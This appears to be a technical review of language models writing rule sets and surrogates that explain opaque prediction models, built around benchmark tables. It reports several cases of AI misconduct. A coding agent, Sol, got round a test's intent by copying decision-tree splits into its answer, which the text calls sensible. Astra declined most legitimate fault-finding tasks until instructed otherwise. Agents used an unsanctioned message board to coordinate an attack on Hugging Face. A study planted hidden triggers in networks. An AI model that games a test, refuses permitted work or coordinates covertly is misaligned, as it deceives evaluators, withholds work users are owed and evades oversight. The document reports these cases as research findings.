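Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. The table shows the average error rate, in percent, by number of training examples on seven tabular datasets, including ones on income, reoffending and strokes. With the coverage tool, the language model can look up p and q for a few candidate rules before choosing one. With hints, the prompt lists the best single condition for each column, which SLIPPER's search found in the full data.

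| | 100 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with the coverage tool | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CLIPPER with hints | 25.1 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| SLIPPER, searching all the examples | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| One request for the whole classifier | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |

The language model helps most when data are scarce. With the coverage tool, CLIPPER led SLIPPER by 1.4 points at 100 examples but trailed by 0.9 at 2,000. With hints, it stayed ahead at larger training sizes. In a stricter comparison, where SLIPPER also had to choose each rule from a sample of 100 examples, CLIPPER had fewer errors at every training size (22.5% against 23.4% at 1,200 examples).

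These differences are small, and some older methods do as well without a language model. At 1,200 examples, boosted stumps had an error of 21.7%, the same as CLIPPER with hints. A boosted stump model here is a sum of 15 trees with one split each, so it is additive and short enough to read.

The advantage was much larger on text. On five sets of reviews and spam messages with 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best of the other methods. This is partly because CLIPPER can write regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "any of *woman*, *female* or *girl*", while SLIPPER can only test for single words. But CLIPPER's error was still only 16.4% when it was also limited to single words, so most of the gain seems to come from prior knowledge of which words belong together. Prior knowledge also helps on tables, where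 error rose slightly when meaningless codes replaced the names.

The five text datasets have been public for years, so the language model may have been trained on them. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model was trained. With 750 examples, CLIPPER had an error of 6.9% and SLIPPER 8.4%. When CLIPPER was restricted to single words, its error rose to 9.0%, slightly worse than SLIPPER's. CLIPPER was also less accurate than SLIPPER on a harder task, choosing which of 55 medical calculators to use based on a patient's notes. With about 3,300 notes, CLIPPER was right 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%.

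The rule sets are usually short. For tabular data, the median number of rules was between 4.5 and 13.5, depending on the version and the amount of data, although one version produced between 1 and 74 rules with 2,000 examples. Each rule can contain several conditions, and a reader has to add up the weights of all the rules that apply.

### Why one request for everything works worse

In the last row of the earlier table, the language model had to write the whole classifier from one sample of 100 examples. With 1,200 training examples available, the classifier's error rate was 24.8%, compared with 22.4% for CLIPPER using the same tool. More data didn't help, probably because the language model still saw only 100 examples.

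CLIPPER draws a new sample in each round, so the language model is shown more of the data over time. Showing it more at once did not help. On a separate group of datasets, increasing the sample from 100 to 400 examples raised the error slightly, from 20.5% to 20.9%. Language models can suggest a plausible condition but are poor at estimating from a long table how often it holds. CLIPPER leaves the counting to ordinary code, which checks every rule on all the data and calculates its weight.

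Writing rules separately also limits the damage from a bad one, because CLIPPER discards it and keeps the others. When a classifier written in one go was rejected in this experiment, only the default prediction was left. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of iteration, since several other things differ too, including the number of calls. The exact form of iteration seems to matter little. When Kumar and colleagues replaced boosting with a simpler scheme that removes examples once a rule covers them, the error at 1,200 examples was 22.5%.

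*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the checking step. It has a language model write a set of rules from labelled examples, runs them, groups the failures by type and asks for corrections. It keeps only corrections that pass a test on held-out data. One task was to find personal information in court decisions. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for items with a fixed format, such as dates and case numbers, and for items defined by meaning, such as people and organisations.

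| | Fixed format | Defined by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All rules in one pass | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| With corrections | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| With corrections that must pass the held-out test | 83.5 | 44.4 |

In one pass, the language model could write good patterns for dates but not for the organisations in these documents. Corrections without the test improved the organisation patterns but made the date patterns worse, because the new patterns overfitted the failures shown in the prompt. Corrections with the test improved both kinds of pattern.

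### RuleChef and general coding agents

Kumar and colleagues compared how well rules from CLIPPER and RuleChef sorted bank customers' questions into five topics. Both methods used the same language model and the same training questions. CLIPPER made fewer errors in all 50 runs. With 200 training questions, its error rate was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%.

Much of this gap comes from questions that RuleChef left unlabelled. Its final rules covered only about half of the test questions, and Kumar and colleagues assigned the rest to the most common topic. Kovács and colleagues designed RuleChef to produce precise rules that people can add to later, so overall error rate is the measure least favourable to it. On complete court decisions, 22 patterns found 72% of the personal information, while a neural network trained on the same task found 92%.

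Kumar and colleagues also compared CLIPPER with coding agents, which can inspect all the data and write and run their own programs. With 250 examples, OpenAI's Sol had an error rate of 22.9% and Anthropic's Opus 5 had 23.0%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error rate of 26.8% as a general coding agent but 23.5% inside CLIPPER. A CLIPPER run cost about $0.04, while runs with four of the other agents, including Opus 5, cost $0.39 to $1.02. Changing the language model inside CLIPPER made less difference, as all six models they tried came within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

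Sol's figure comes from a second attempt. The original instructions required readable if-then rules but didn't forbid using an existing learning algorithm to find them. Sol installed a standard machine-learning package in 10 of 24 runs. In one of these, it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits into its answer as ordinary comparisons. Sol's average error under the original instructions was 20.7%, lower than any figure in the table for 250 examples. It rose to 22.9% after Kumar and colleagues banned the use of existing learning algorithms.

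This was cheating in a test of language models, but it was a sensible way to work for somebody who only wants a good rule set, so it may be better to give an agent a tree-fitting program than to forbid one. Because an agent can work this way, a reader can't tell from the finished rules whether they came from an algorithm, from examples or from prior knowledge.

### Simple text patterns in an incident investigation

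Investigators already use language models to write simple classifiers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with AI agents to design regular expressions that sorted the 1.2 million entries in its copy of the board by type. For example, an entry starting with "zzHOLD" counted as coordination and one starting with "zzASK" as a question.

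This worked because the agents on the board had adopted fixed prefixes. METR used a language model to classify messages by project, because a message's project depends on context. METR left about 82,000 entries uncategorised rather than add patterns it trusted less.

Anyone could read these patterns, but METR is not fully confident that they do what it intended, because AI agents wrote most of the details and nobody had time to inspect each one closely.

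### Making the rules describe an opaque model

Like Aug-GAM and Aug-Tree, CLIPPER learned from true labels. If it learned from the outputs of an opaque model f instead, p and q would refer to the cases that f marks as positive or negative, and step 5 would accept a rule for matching f rather than for matching the true labels.

The prompt would also have to change. If it names the class as "income above $50,000", the language model will probably look for things that make people rich. The prompt should instead tell it to describe the cases that f marks as high earners, including any that look like mistakes. Prior knowledge will still influence which rules the language model proposes, but the acceptance test will reject any that don't match f on the full sample. The test can't supply missing rules, so the rule set will leave out any odd behavior of f that the proposed rules don't capture.

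Fitting rules to the outputs of an opaque model f could be easier or harder than fitting them to real outcomes. Two applicants with identical features can have different outcomes, so no rule set can predict every outcome correctly. Most opaque models give such applicants the same output, which removes this limit. But the later rounds would concentrate on f's peculiarities, where knowledge of the world helps least. CLIPPER might also lose the lead it had over SLIPPER on small tables, since f can label extra inputs.

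RuleChef has a mode that learns from another model's outputs. It records the outputs, writes rules from them and sends later inputs to the rules when they apply. A user can limit it to using rules whose measured precision exceeds a threshold. Since the labels come from the model, this precision is the rule's fidelity to the model on the cases the rule covers. *MoRE-LLM* (2025) also combines an opaque model with rules that explain only part of the input space, and it uses a language model to guide the process.

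Kovács and colleagues evaluate this mode on the bank customers' questions, using labels from a language model. That model labels more than 98% of the test questions correctly, so high fidelity to it would show little beyond high accuracy.

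## Querying an opaque model and writing a surrogate from its answers

CLIPPER and RuleChef learn from examples already collected, but a language model that can query the opaque model f can choose its own. It can make up an applicant, look at f's output, change one feature and look again, then write a surrogate that fits the outputs. In November 2026, two studies by Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang tested how well this works on medical prediction models whose contents or flaws they knew. Earlier systems had done parts of this.

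### MaNtLE and SASC

*MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023) trains T5-Large, a small language model, to describe a classifier from a handful of its predictions. The training data are about 200,000 artificial classification tasks with known descriptions. The model reads 10 to 12 inputs with the classifier's predictions and writes an if-then sentence, often with a word such as "likely" or "seldom" to show how often the rule holds. The best version writes a sentence about each feature and keeps the one that agrees most often with those predictions.

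The table compares MaNtLE with LIME and with Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the classifier nearly always gives the same prediction. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the explanation leads to the same prediction as the classifier's, averaged over 12 classifiers. Menon and colleagues allowed each method at most 15 queries, which severely handicaps LIME because it normally uses thousands.

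| | Cases used for the explanation | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE, best version | 72.2 | 55.4 |
| Anchors | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| LIME | 52.7 | 50.6 |

Menon and colleagues emphasise the first column, where MaNtLE leads. On new cases, MaNtLE did worse than Anchors and not much better than chance, probably because a sentence can fit ten examples by luck. People still found its explanations useful. On income data, 46% of their guesses about the classifier improved after they read MaNtLE's explanations, compared with 19% for Anchors and 15% for LIME.

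SASC (Summarize and Score) tests its descriptions on new inputs. It explains any function that turns a text into a number, such as one unit inside a language model. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, start by running the function on many three-word phrases. GPT-3 reads 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest outputs and proposes five descriptions, such as "sports". For each description, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it (T⁺) and ten that don't (T⁻). The score is the difference in the function's average output, divided by its standard deviation σ_f:

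$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{mean} f(T^{+}) - \operatorname{mean} f(T^{-})}{\sigma_f}$$

In D5, a second language model judged whether a description was true of a text. SASC instead scores a description using the outputs of f on sentences written by GPT-3. On 54 artificial functions with known topics, SASC found the right description 88% of the time, compared with 75% without the scoring step. When the phrases came from text on other topics, accuracy fell to 67% with scoring and 54% without it. A SASC description can suggest a question for a surrogate to use, but it can't replace the surrogate because it covers only the inputs with the highest outputs.

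### Agents that choose their own queries

FIND is a collection of over 2,000 functions with known definitions, built to test whether a language model can work out what a function does by calling it. Some functions act on numbers and others on strings of letters or on words. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The language model picks the inputs, sees the outputs, and then describes the function in words, code or both.

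*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested how well four language models could describe functions. GPT-4 did best, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The code it wrote came close enough to the original for 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the string functions. It often got the general pattern right but missed an exception that applied to a small part of the inputs.

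Sometimes GPT-4 got the right data but misread it. One function fell smoothly from 9.7 to 0.7, with the midpoint of the drop at x = 5.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7, but the code it then wrote put the whole drop between −6 and 0.

The choice of inputs also mattered. GPT-4 tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten words to start with, two of them relevant, its success rate on functions of this kind rose from 56% to 89%. But it also reached 89% with those ten words without making any queries, so its queries seem to have added nothing on these functions. On factual relations such as countries and capitals, its queries raised the rate from 74% to 92%.

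Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, studied why queries help. GPT-4o had to identify hidden programs, formal languages and equations. It stopped improving after about ten randomly chosen examples, but kept improving when it could also choose queries. It did worse when given the same queries and answers without having chosen them, so part of the benefit comes from testing its own hypotheses rather than from better data. People examined 20 failures on the programs and found that 17 were overcomplicated rules.

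### Detecting an interaction from four predictions

An additive surrogate can't represent an interaction, so whoever writes the surrogate needs to know whether f contains one. Four queries are enough for a first test. Suppose the bank's model returns log-odds, the number that the logistic function converts to a probability, with 0 meaning 50%. The language model makes up an applicant and changes only the number of missed payments and the debt (all numbers invented):

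1. With no missed payments and debt at 20% of income, f returns −3.0.
2. With three missed payments and the same debt, f returns −2.8. The missed payments add 0.2.
3. With no missed payments and debt at 50%, f returns −2.4. The debt adds 0.6.
4. If the two effects simply add up, three missed payments and debt at 50% should give −3.0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = −2.2. But f returns −0.6, which is 1.6 higher.

The 1.6 is the interaction. Writing f(m, d) for the output with m missed payments and debt d, the calculation is

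$$I = f(3, 50) - f(3, 20) - f(0, 50) + f(0, 20) = -0.6 + 2.8 + 2.4 - 3.0 = 1.6$$

For an additive model, I is always zero, because each feature value's contribution is added once and subtracted once. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* does the same calculation with house prices, where a big house in a good location costs 100,000 more than the separate effects of size and location account for.

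The surrogate could now include the product of missed payments and debt, with a weight of 1.6 / (3 × 30) = 0.018. But four predictions can't show that a product is the right form. If it is, lowering the higher debt from 50% to 35% should halve I to 0.8. If f instead applies a rule that starts at 40% debt, I should fall to 0. Two more queries at 35% would distinguish these two cases. The language model also needs to repeat the test on different applicants, since the interaction may depend on a third feature, such as employment.

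Product terms also make the other weights harder to interpret. To reproduce the four predictions, the surrogate needs a weight of −0.29 for missed payments, even though missed payments raised the risk at both levels of debt. The negative weight is the effect the surrogate assigns to missed payments for applicants with no debt, and none of the queries to f covered such applicants.

The test's result depends on what f returns. If the bank's service returned only "default" or "repay", the test would miss the interaction, because all four log-odds are below zero and all four answers would be "repay". If f returns probabilities, the test can show an interaction that is absent from the log-odds. For example, log-odds of −3, −2, −2 and −1 contain no interaction, but the matching probabilities of 4.7%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 26.9% give I = 7.8 percentage points.

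A test like this usually takes few queries. With 25 yes-or-no features there are 300 pairs, and testing every pair on one made-up applicant takes 326 queries. The H-statistic, a standard measure of interaction strength, averages over a whole dataset instead. *Feature Interaction* explains that it can take 2n² predictions for one pair of features when there are n cases, which is 200 million for 10,000 applicants.

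### Reading a network with and without a calculator

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could tell what small neural networks do by reading their weights. Critics objected that the report mixed up reading weights directly with running code to analyse them. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested the two separately.

They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. Most of the networks had 20 inputs. Ten were clinical and the other ten were laboratory values named l₁ to l₁₀, about which Astra could have no medical knowledge. Some networks learned from data with a planted relationship among these values. Either the risk rose once l₃ passed 6, or it rose only when l₅ and l₈ were both high. The planted interaction added this amount to the log-odds:

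$$1.6\, s(l_5)\, s(l_8), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(x-5)}}$$

The function s rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as x passes 5.

Astra had to explain each network and write a surrogate for it under one of three conditions. It had either the weights in the prompt and no tools, a calculator that held the weights and could run the network, or a calculator that only returned the network's predictions. A program counted the planted relationship as recovered if the surrogate contained it with the right sign and at least half its strength in the network.

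The table shows how often this happened, with the range of R² in brackets. R² is the share of the variation in the network's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces.

| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 (0.41–0.89) | 3 of 3 (0.88) | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 (0.33–0.92) | not tested | not tested |
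| 3,457 | 4 of 6 (0.33–0.88) | 6 of 6 (0.92–0.96) | 6 of 6 (0.92–0.96) |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 (0.96–0.98) | 6 of 6 (0.96–0.98) |

Astra with a calculator recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, including those on two other network shapes. In 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship, it never reported one at the places where Liu and Yang usually planted them. Three other GPT-6 models were about as accurate with the calculator.

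Without tools, Astra did find real relationships in the smallest networks, which had 105 weights. Liu and Yang reordered the units in two of these networks and flipped the signs of half the units, which changes every weight but not the predictions. Astra found the same relationships at almost the same strength.

The failures in the larger networks had a clear cause. Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned for many different patients. Instead, it took one patient with every input in the middle of its range, worked out how the log-odds respond to a small change in each input, and used those slopes for all patients. The slopes from this local linearisation were correct only for patients close to the middle.

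The planted interaction shows how inaccurate this can be. It adds 0.4 to the log-odds in the middle, where l₅ and l₈ are both 5, and its slope there is 0.4 with respect to each variable. The table applies those slopes to other patients and leaves out everything else in the network.

| l₅ | l₈ | Planted interaction | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
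| 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The four-prediction test gives 1.6 for the planted interaction, but 2.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 2.0 = 0 for the linearisation. So the surrogate loses the interaction and adds a false, strong separate effect for each value. LIME's weights are also local, but LIME presents them as local.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, similarly found that Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, did accurate arithmetic on parts of a network and filled in the rest from what it knew about public datasets. The networks were image networks with about 125,000 weights.

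### Why predictions were enough

Seeing the weights made no measurable difference once Astra had a calculator. This isn't very surprising, because a surrogate only has to reproduce the network's outputs, and the calculator returned the output for any patient Astra made up. The weights determine the same outputs, but only through further calculation. The network was also a smooth function of 20 inputs, so Astra could make enough queries to cover their range.

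In a second test with a more realistic fault, Liu and Yang trained a network on data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. This might happen if families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds of death for this group were 1.60 too low. Astra had to find groups whose predicted risk didn't fit their other characteristics.

With a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three in which it had only the network's predictions, and it located the group's boundaries almost exactly. It made up a balanced population, fitted an additive model to the network's predictions, and searched for groups where the two differed. In six runs on a network without the fault, it wrongly reported one once.

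A simple program that tried combinations of up to three conditions and an age limit found the group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang designed the program's search knowing what kind of group to look for, while Astra designed its own search.

The wording of the instructions also affected whether Astra attempted a task. Without tools and with only a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing faults. One reason it gave was that a group's risk can't be too low unless someone defines what it should be. When a longer instruction told it to choose a sensible reference and continue, it declined none of 24 tasks.

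Repairing the network was the only task that required the weights, and it was the task Astra did worst. The goal was to raise the affected group's log-odds by 1.6 without changing other patients' log-odds. With a calculator, Astra raised the group's by about 1.5 but also changed other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script did slightly better and took 0.2 seconds.

Astra also reported noise that the networks had learned. For each network without a planted relationship, it listed three to eight unexpected relationships. These were present in the network, as small fluctuations of about 0.3 to 0.5 in the log-odds, but not in the simulated patients. Comparing several networks doesn't necessarily expose such artefacts. Three networks trained on resamples of the same patients all contained a negative interaction between l₃ and l₁₀ that Liu and Yang had not put into the data.

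### Thirty-two models of stroke patients

The second study, in Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), used data from real patients in the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in the 1990s. The inputs were 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The training set was the first 11,749 patients to join, and the test set was the other 7,686.

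Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model with up to ten interactions), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They trained one of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months, making eight models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in each copy, making 32 models including the originals. Logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine are fairly readable, and were opaque here only because Astra couldn't inspect them.

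A planted flaw is an amount δ(x) added to the model's log-odds f(x):

- **Subgroup.** δ is −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being female and having lost part of the visual field. This turns a risk of 50% into 27%. The subgroups held 6% to 13% of the training patients.
- **Reversed direction.** A known risk factor lowers the risk instead of raising it. If x′ is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value, δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x′)). For a patient whose drowsiness raises the log-odds from −2 to −1, δ is −2, so the flawed model returns −3.
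- **Step.** δ is +1.0 or −1.0 above an arbitrary cut-off, such as a blood pressure of 159.

Astra's only tool was a calculator that ran Python code and included a function, `predict(X)`, which returned the log-odds for a whole table of made-up patients at once. Astra never saw a patient's record, the weights or the code that added the flaw. The prompt named the kind of model, the outcome and the inputs, but did not mention planted flaws. Astra examined each model three times, which took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to the calculator. Liu and Yang checked every call and found no attempt in these runs to look inside the tool or the model.

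Each reply had to end with a block that a program could read. It began with a surrogate of this form:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \sum_m \gamma_m \max(x_{j_m} - k_m,\, 0) + \sum_{j<l} \theta_{jl}\, x_j x_l$$

The terms with max are hinges. For example, 0.03 × max(age − 70, 0) adds nothing up to age 70 and 0.03 for each year after that. The block also contained a list of problems and a list of relationships that doctors would not expect. A report of a step, for instance, had to include the input, the cut-off and the size of the jump.

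A program then checked the reported findings against rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run. A reported subgroup counted as the planted one if at least half of the patients in either subgroup were in both, and Astra gave a departure of −0.5 or lower. A reported reversal had to name the right factor, and a reported step had to name the right input and direction, with a cut-off close to the planted one.

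### Faithful surrogates with 128 terms

For comparison, an analyst fitted a 42-term surrogate to each model's outputs. Each surrogate had two interactions chosen in advance and curves for the three continuous inputs. The table shows the average R² on the later patients.

| | Astra's surrogates | Analyst's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
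| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

Astra's surrogates matched 28 of the 32 models more closely. For the two unflawed neural networks, access to the weights made almost no difference (0.951 with them and 0.947 without).

But Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about three times as many as the analyst's, and about 25 of these were products of two inputs. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician couldn't read such a formula at a glance. The comparison also doesn't show that Astra is better than an ordinary fitting program at choosing terms, because no such program was given the same number of terms.

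A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss the flaw. The analyst's surrogates for the logistic regressions all had an R² of at least 0.968, but two of those regressions had planted subgroups that the analyst's formula had no term to represent.

### Nearly every planted flaw, and many other reports

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models. It missed the smallest reversal, in which visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) lowered the predicted risk of death. The disorder's average effect before the reversal was 0.29, while the other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75.

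Liu and Yang also wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24 using only queries. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to devise its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge to recognise a reversal. The script would still be the better choice for a hospital that already knows what to look for.

Astra also reported many other problems, 1,132 in total, of which a program could check 1,089. The check asked whether the problem was there on average and, for subgroups and steps, whether it was at least 0.25 in size. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail. In fact 60% did. After seeing this, they sorted the failed reports by what the model really does:

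| | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but too small | True only for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong directions | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroups | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports were therefore real but minor. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines make predictions in steps by design, and Astra listed about 20 problems per run for them, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. The 164 reports that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model are more worrying. They make up 15% of all checkable reports, but 55% of the reports that a factor works in the wrong direction.

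In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted flaw first. This ranking helps only if the reader already knows that the model has a serious flaw, because Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on unflawed models. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those 21 runs and wasn't in the model at all in 11.

Opus 5.5 had similar trouble in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), where it read, without tools, the weights of small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but cleared only two of five healthy ones unless the researchers pressed it for an answer.

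A false report is easy to test when the model is available for queries. A program can measure a reported step or subgroup directly, without data about patients' outcomes. Liu and Yang recommend having a language model propose problems that a program checks before a person reads them.

### Unexpected relationships in later patients

A surprising relationship in a medical model could be a discovery or noise. In the eight unflawed models, Astra found 601 relationships that were not on the list of established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested each one on the patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if, after adjusting for all the other inputs, it had the predicted direction and its 95% interval excluded zero.

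| | Relationships | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression scan of the training data | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% | 12% |

The regression scan searched the training data without a language model. The second column favors the scan because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. The two were about equal in the last column, which is a fairer comparison. If each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of those.

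The surrogates were meant to match the models, which contained noise, so a low rate here doesn't mean the surrogates failed. Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold only weakly predicted which ones did.

### What the stroke study did not test

The prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it asked for exactly the three kinds of problem that Liu and Yang had planted. The results therefore don't show whether Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it, which is where it would be most useful compared with a script. The flaws were also large. Astra missed only one, the smallest reversal, which suggests that smaller flaws would be harder to find, but one case can't show how quickly performance would drop.

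All 32 models came from one dataset, and only one language model examined them. The stroke trial is famous and its data are public, so Astra may have been trained on some of its results. This could have helped it propose relationships, but is less likely to have helped it find the flaws, which weren't in the data.

Astra also had nearly unlimited queries, and each one returned exact log-odds. A commercial service might charge for each prediction, limit the number of queries or return only a category. In the study by Nusrat and Nusrat, Opus 5.5 was limited to 150 requests when it worked without the weights. It still found the broken rules and a shifted threshold faster than it did by reading the weights.

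Narrow flaws are harder to find with any method based on queries. Nusrat and Nusrat planted a hidden trigger in three of their networks. These networks should refer every request that names a missing body structure to a specialist, but they failed to do so when the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. If volumes range evenly from 80 to 400 and one request in five names a missing structure, only one random request in 400 activates the trigger. A sample of 150 random requests then has a 31% chance of containing at least one such request. Opus 5.5 read the weights, which contain the trigger, but found it in only one of the three networks.

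## Programs revised until they match a neural network's decisions

Astra's surrogates imitated models that return one number per patient. Other opaque models, called policies, make a series of decisions, and each decision changes the situation for the next one.

*Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks (EPB), a method for imitating neural networks that plan delivery routes. A language model writes a set of short programs and revises them until their combined choices match the network's. Unlike CLIPPER, which learned its rules from true labels, EPB learns from the network's outputs.

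The travelling-salesman task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. The number of possible routes grows so quickly that nobody can check them all, even for a few dozen cities.

Duan and colleagues imitated two networks, POMO and LEHD, which build a route one stop at a time. In each situation s, the network f returns a probability f(a | s) for every unvisited city a. They also used a delivery task, in which each customer has a demand and a vehicle with limited capacity must keep returning to a depot.

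### Programs, router and loss

Each program is a Python function that scores every possible next stop. One of the programs for POMO uses this formula:

$$\text{score} = -(\text{distance from the current city}) + \alpha \times (\text{distance to the nearest other unvisited city})$$

Here α rises from 1.5 at the start of the tour to 3.5 at the end. Suppose one city is 0.10 away and 0.02 from its nearest neighbour, while another is 0.15 away and 0.08 from its nearest neighbour. At the start, the first city scores −0.07 and the second −0.03. The program therefore ranks the second, more isolated city higher, since it might require a long detour if left until later.

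EPB converts each program's scores into probabilities V_m(a | s). A router, which is a small neural network, then gives program m a weight w_m(s) that depends on the situation. The surrogate's output is the weighted average:

$$g(a \mid s) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(s)\, V_m(a \mid s)$$

The router calculates each weight partly from the stops that the program currently recommends, so EPB can add or remove programs without changing the router's design. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between f and g, which is zero when their probabilities are identical:

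$$\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g) = \sum_a f(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{f(a \mid s)}{g(a \mid s)}$$

### Finding the program to blame

Ordinary gradient descent can adjust the router but not the text of a program. EPB therefore has to work out which programs need rewriting, and in which situations they fail. It uses this score:

$$\text{blame}_m(s) = w_m(s) \times \mathbf{1}[\text{top choice of } m \text{ differs from top choice of } f] \times \mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, V_m)$$

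The middle factor is 1 if the program's top choice is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose f gives city A 90%, city B 10% and city C nothing, and the bank contains three programs (all numbers invented):

| | Weight | A | B | C | Top choice wrong? | KL from f | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | yes | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Program 2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | no | 0.42 | 0 |
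| Program 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | yes | 2.56 | 0.26 |
| Surrogate | | 0.335 | 0.465 | 0.20 | yes | | |

The surrogate chooses B instead of A. Program 3 is furthest from f, but program 1 contributes more to the error because the router gives it six times as much weight as program 3.

For each program, EPB selects the situations with the highest blame. A language model reads the code, the current position and the top choices of f and the program. It writes a short diagnosis of what the code computes, what it missed about f's choice, why that choice scored too low and what kind of change would help. For example, the diagnosis might be that the code doesn't account for how isolated city A is.

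A second call uses these diagnoses to rewrite the program. EPB keeps the new version only if it brings the surrogate closer to f on held-out situations. If several rewrites fail, the language model revises the plain-language description of the strategy and writes new code from the revised description.

When progress stalls, EPB also changes the number of programs. To add programs, it collects situations in which every existing program does badly, since changing the weights is unlikely to fix those. The language model sorts these situations into types of failure and proposes a program for each type. EPB improves the candidates and adds those that cover enough new cases. To drop programs, it tries removing each one and deletes the one whose removal raises the loss least, as long as the increase is very small.

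The three most expensive surrogates took about 5,500 to 9,700 language-model calls each. The finished surrogate needs none.

### Agreement and route length

The table shows results for POMO with 100 stops. Agreement is how often the surrogate's top choice matches POMO's, measured along POMO's own routes. Extra length is how much longer the surrogate's routes are than POMO's when both always take the most probable stop. All figures are percentages.

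| | Agreement, travelling salesman | Extra length | Agreement, deliveries | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPB | 94.1 | 3.8 | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| One program written by Fable 5.1 | 84.6 | 9.0 | 66.2 | 14.4 |
| One program written by GPT-6 | 84.2 | 11.0 | 67.8 | 16.4 |
| Decision tree | 84.7 | 20.1 | 69.2 | 28.6 |
| Additive model | 86.5 | 13.7 | 68.6 | 19.4 |
| Several decision trees with a router | 83.4 | 20.8 | 71.0 | 15.6 |

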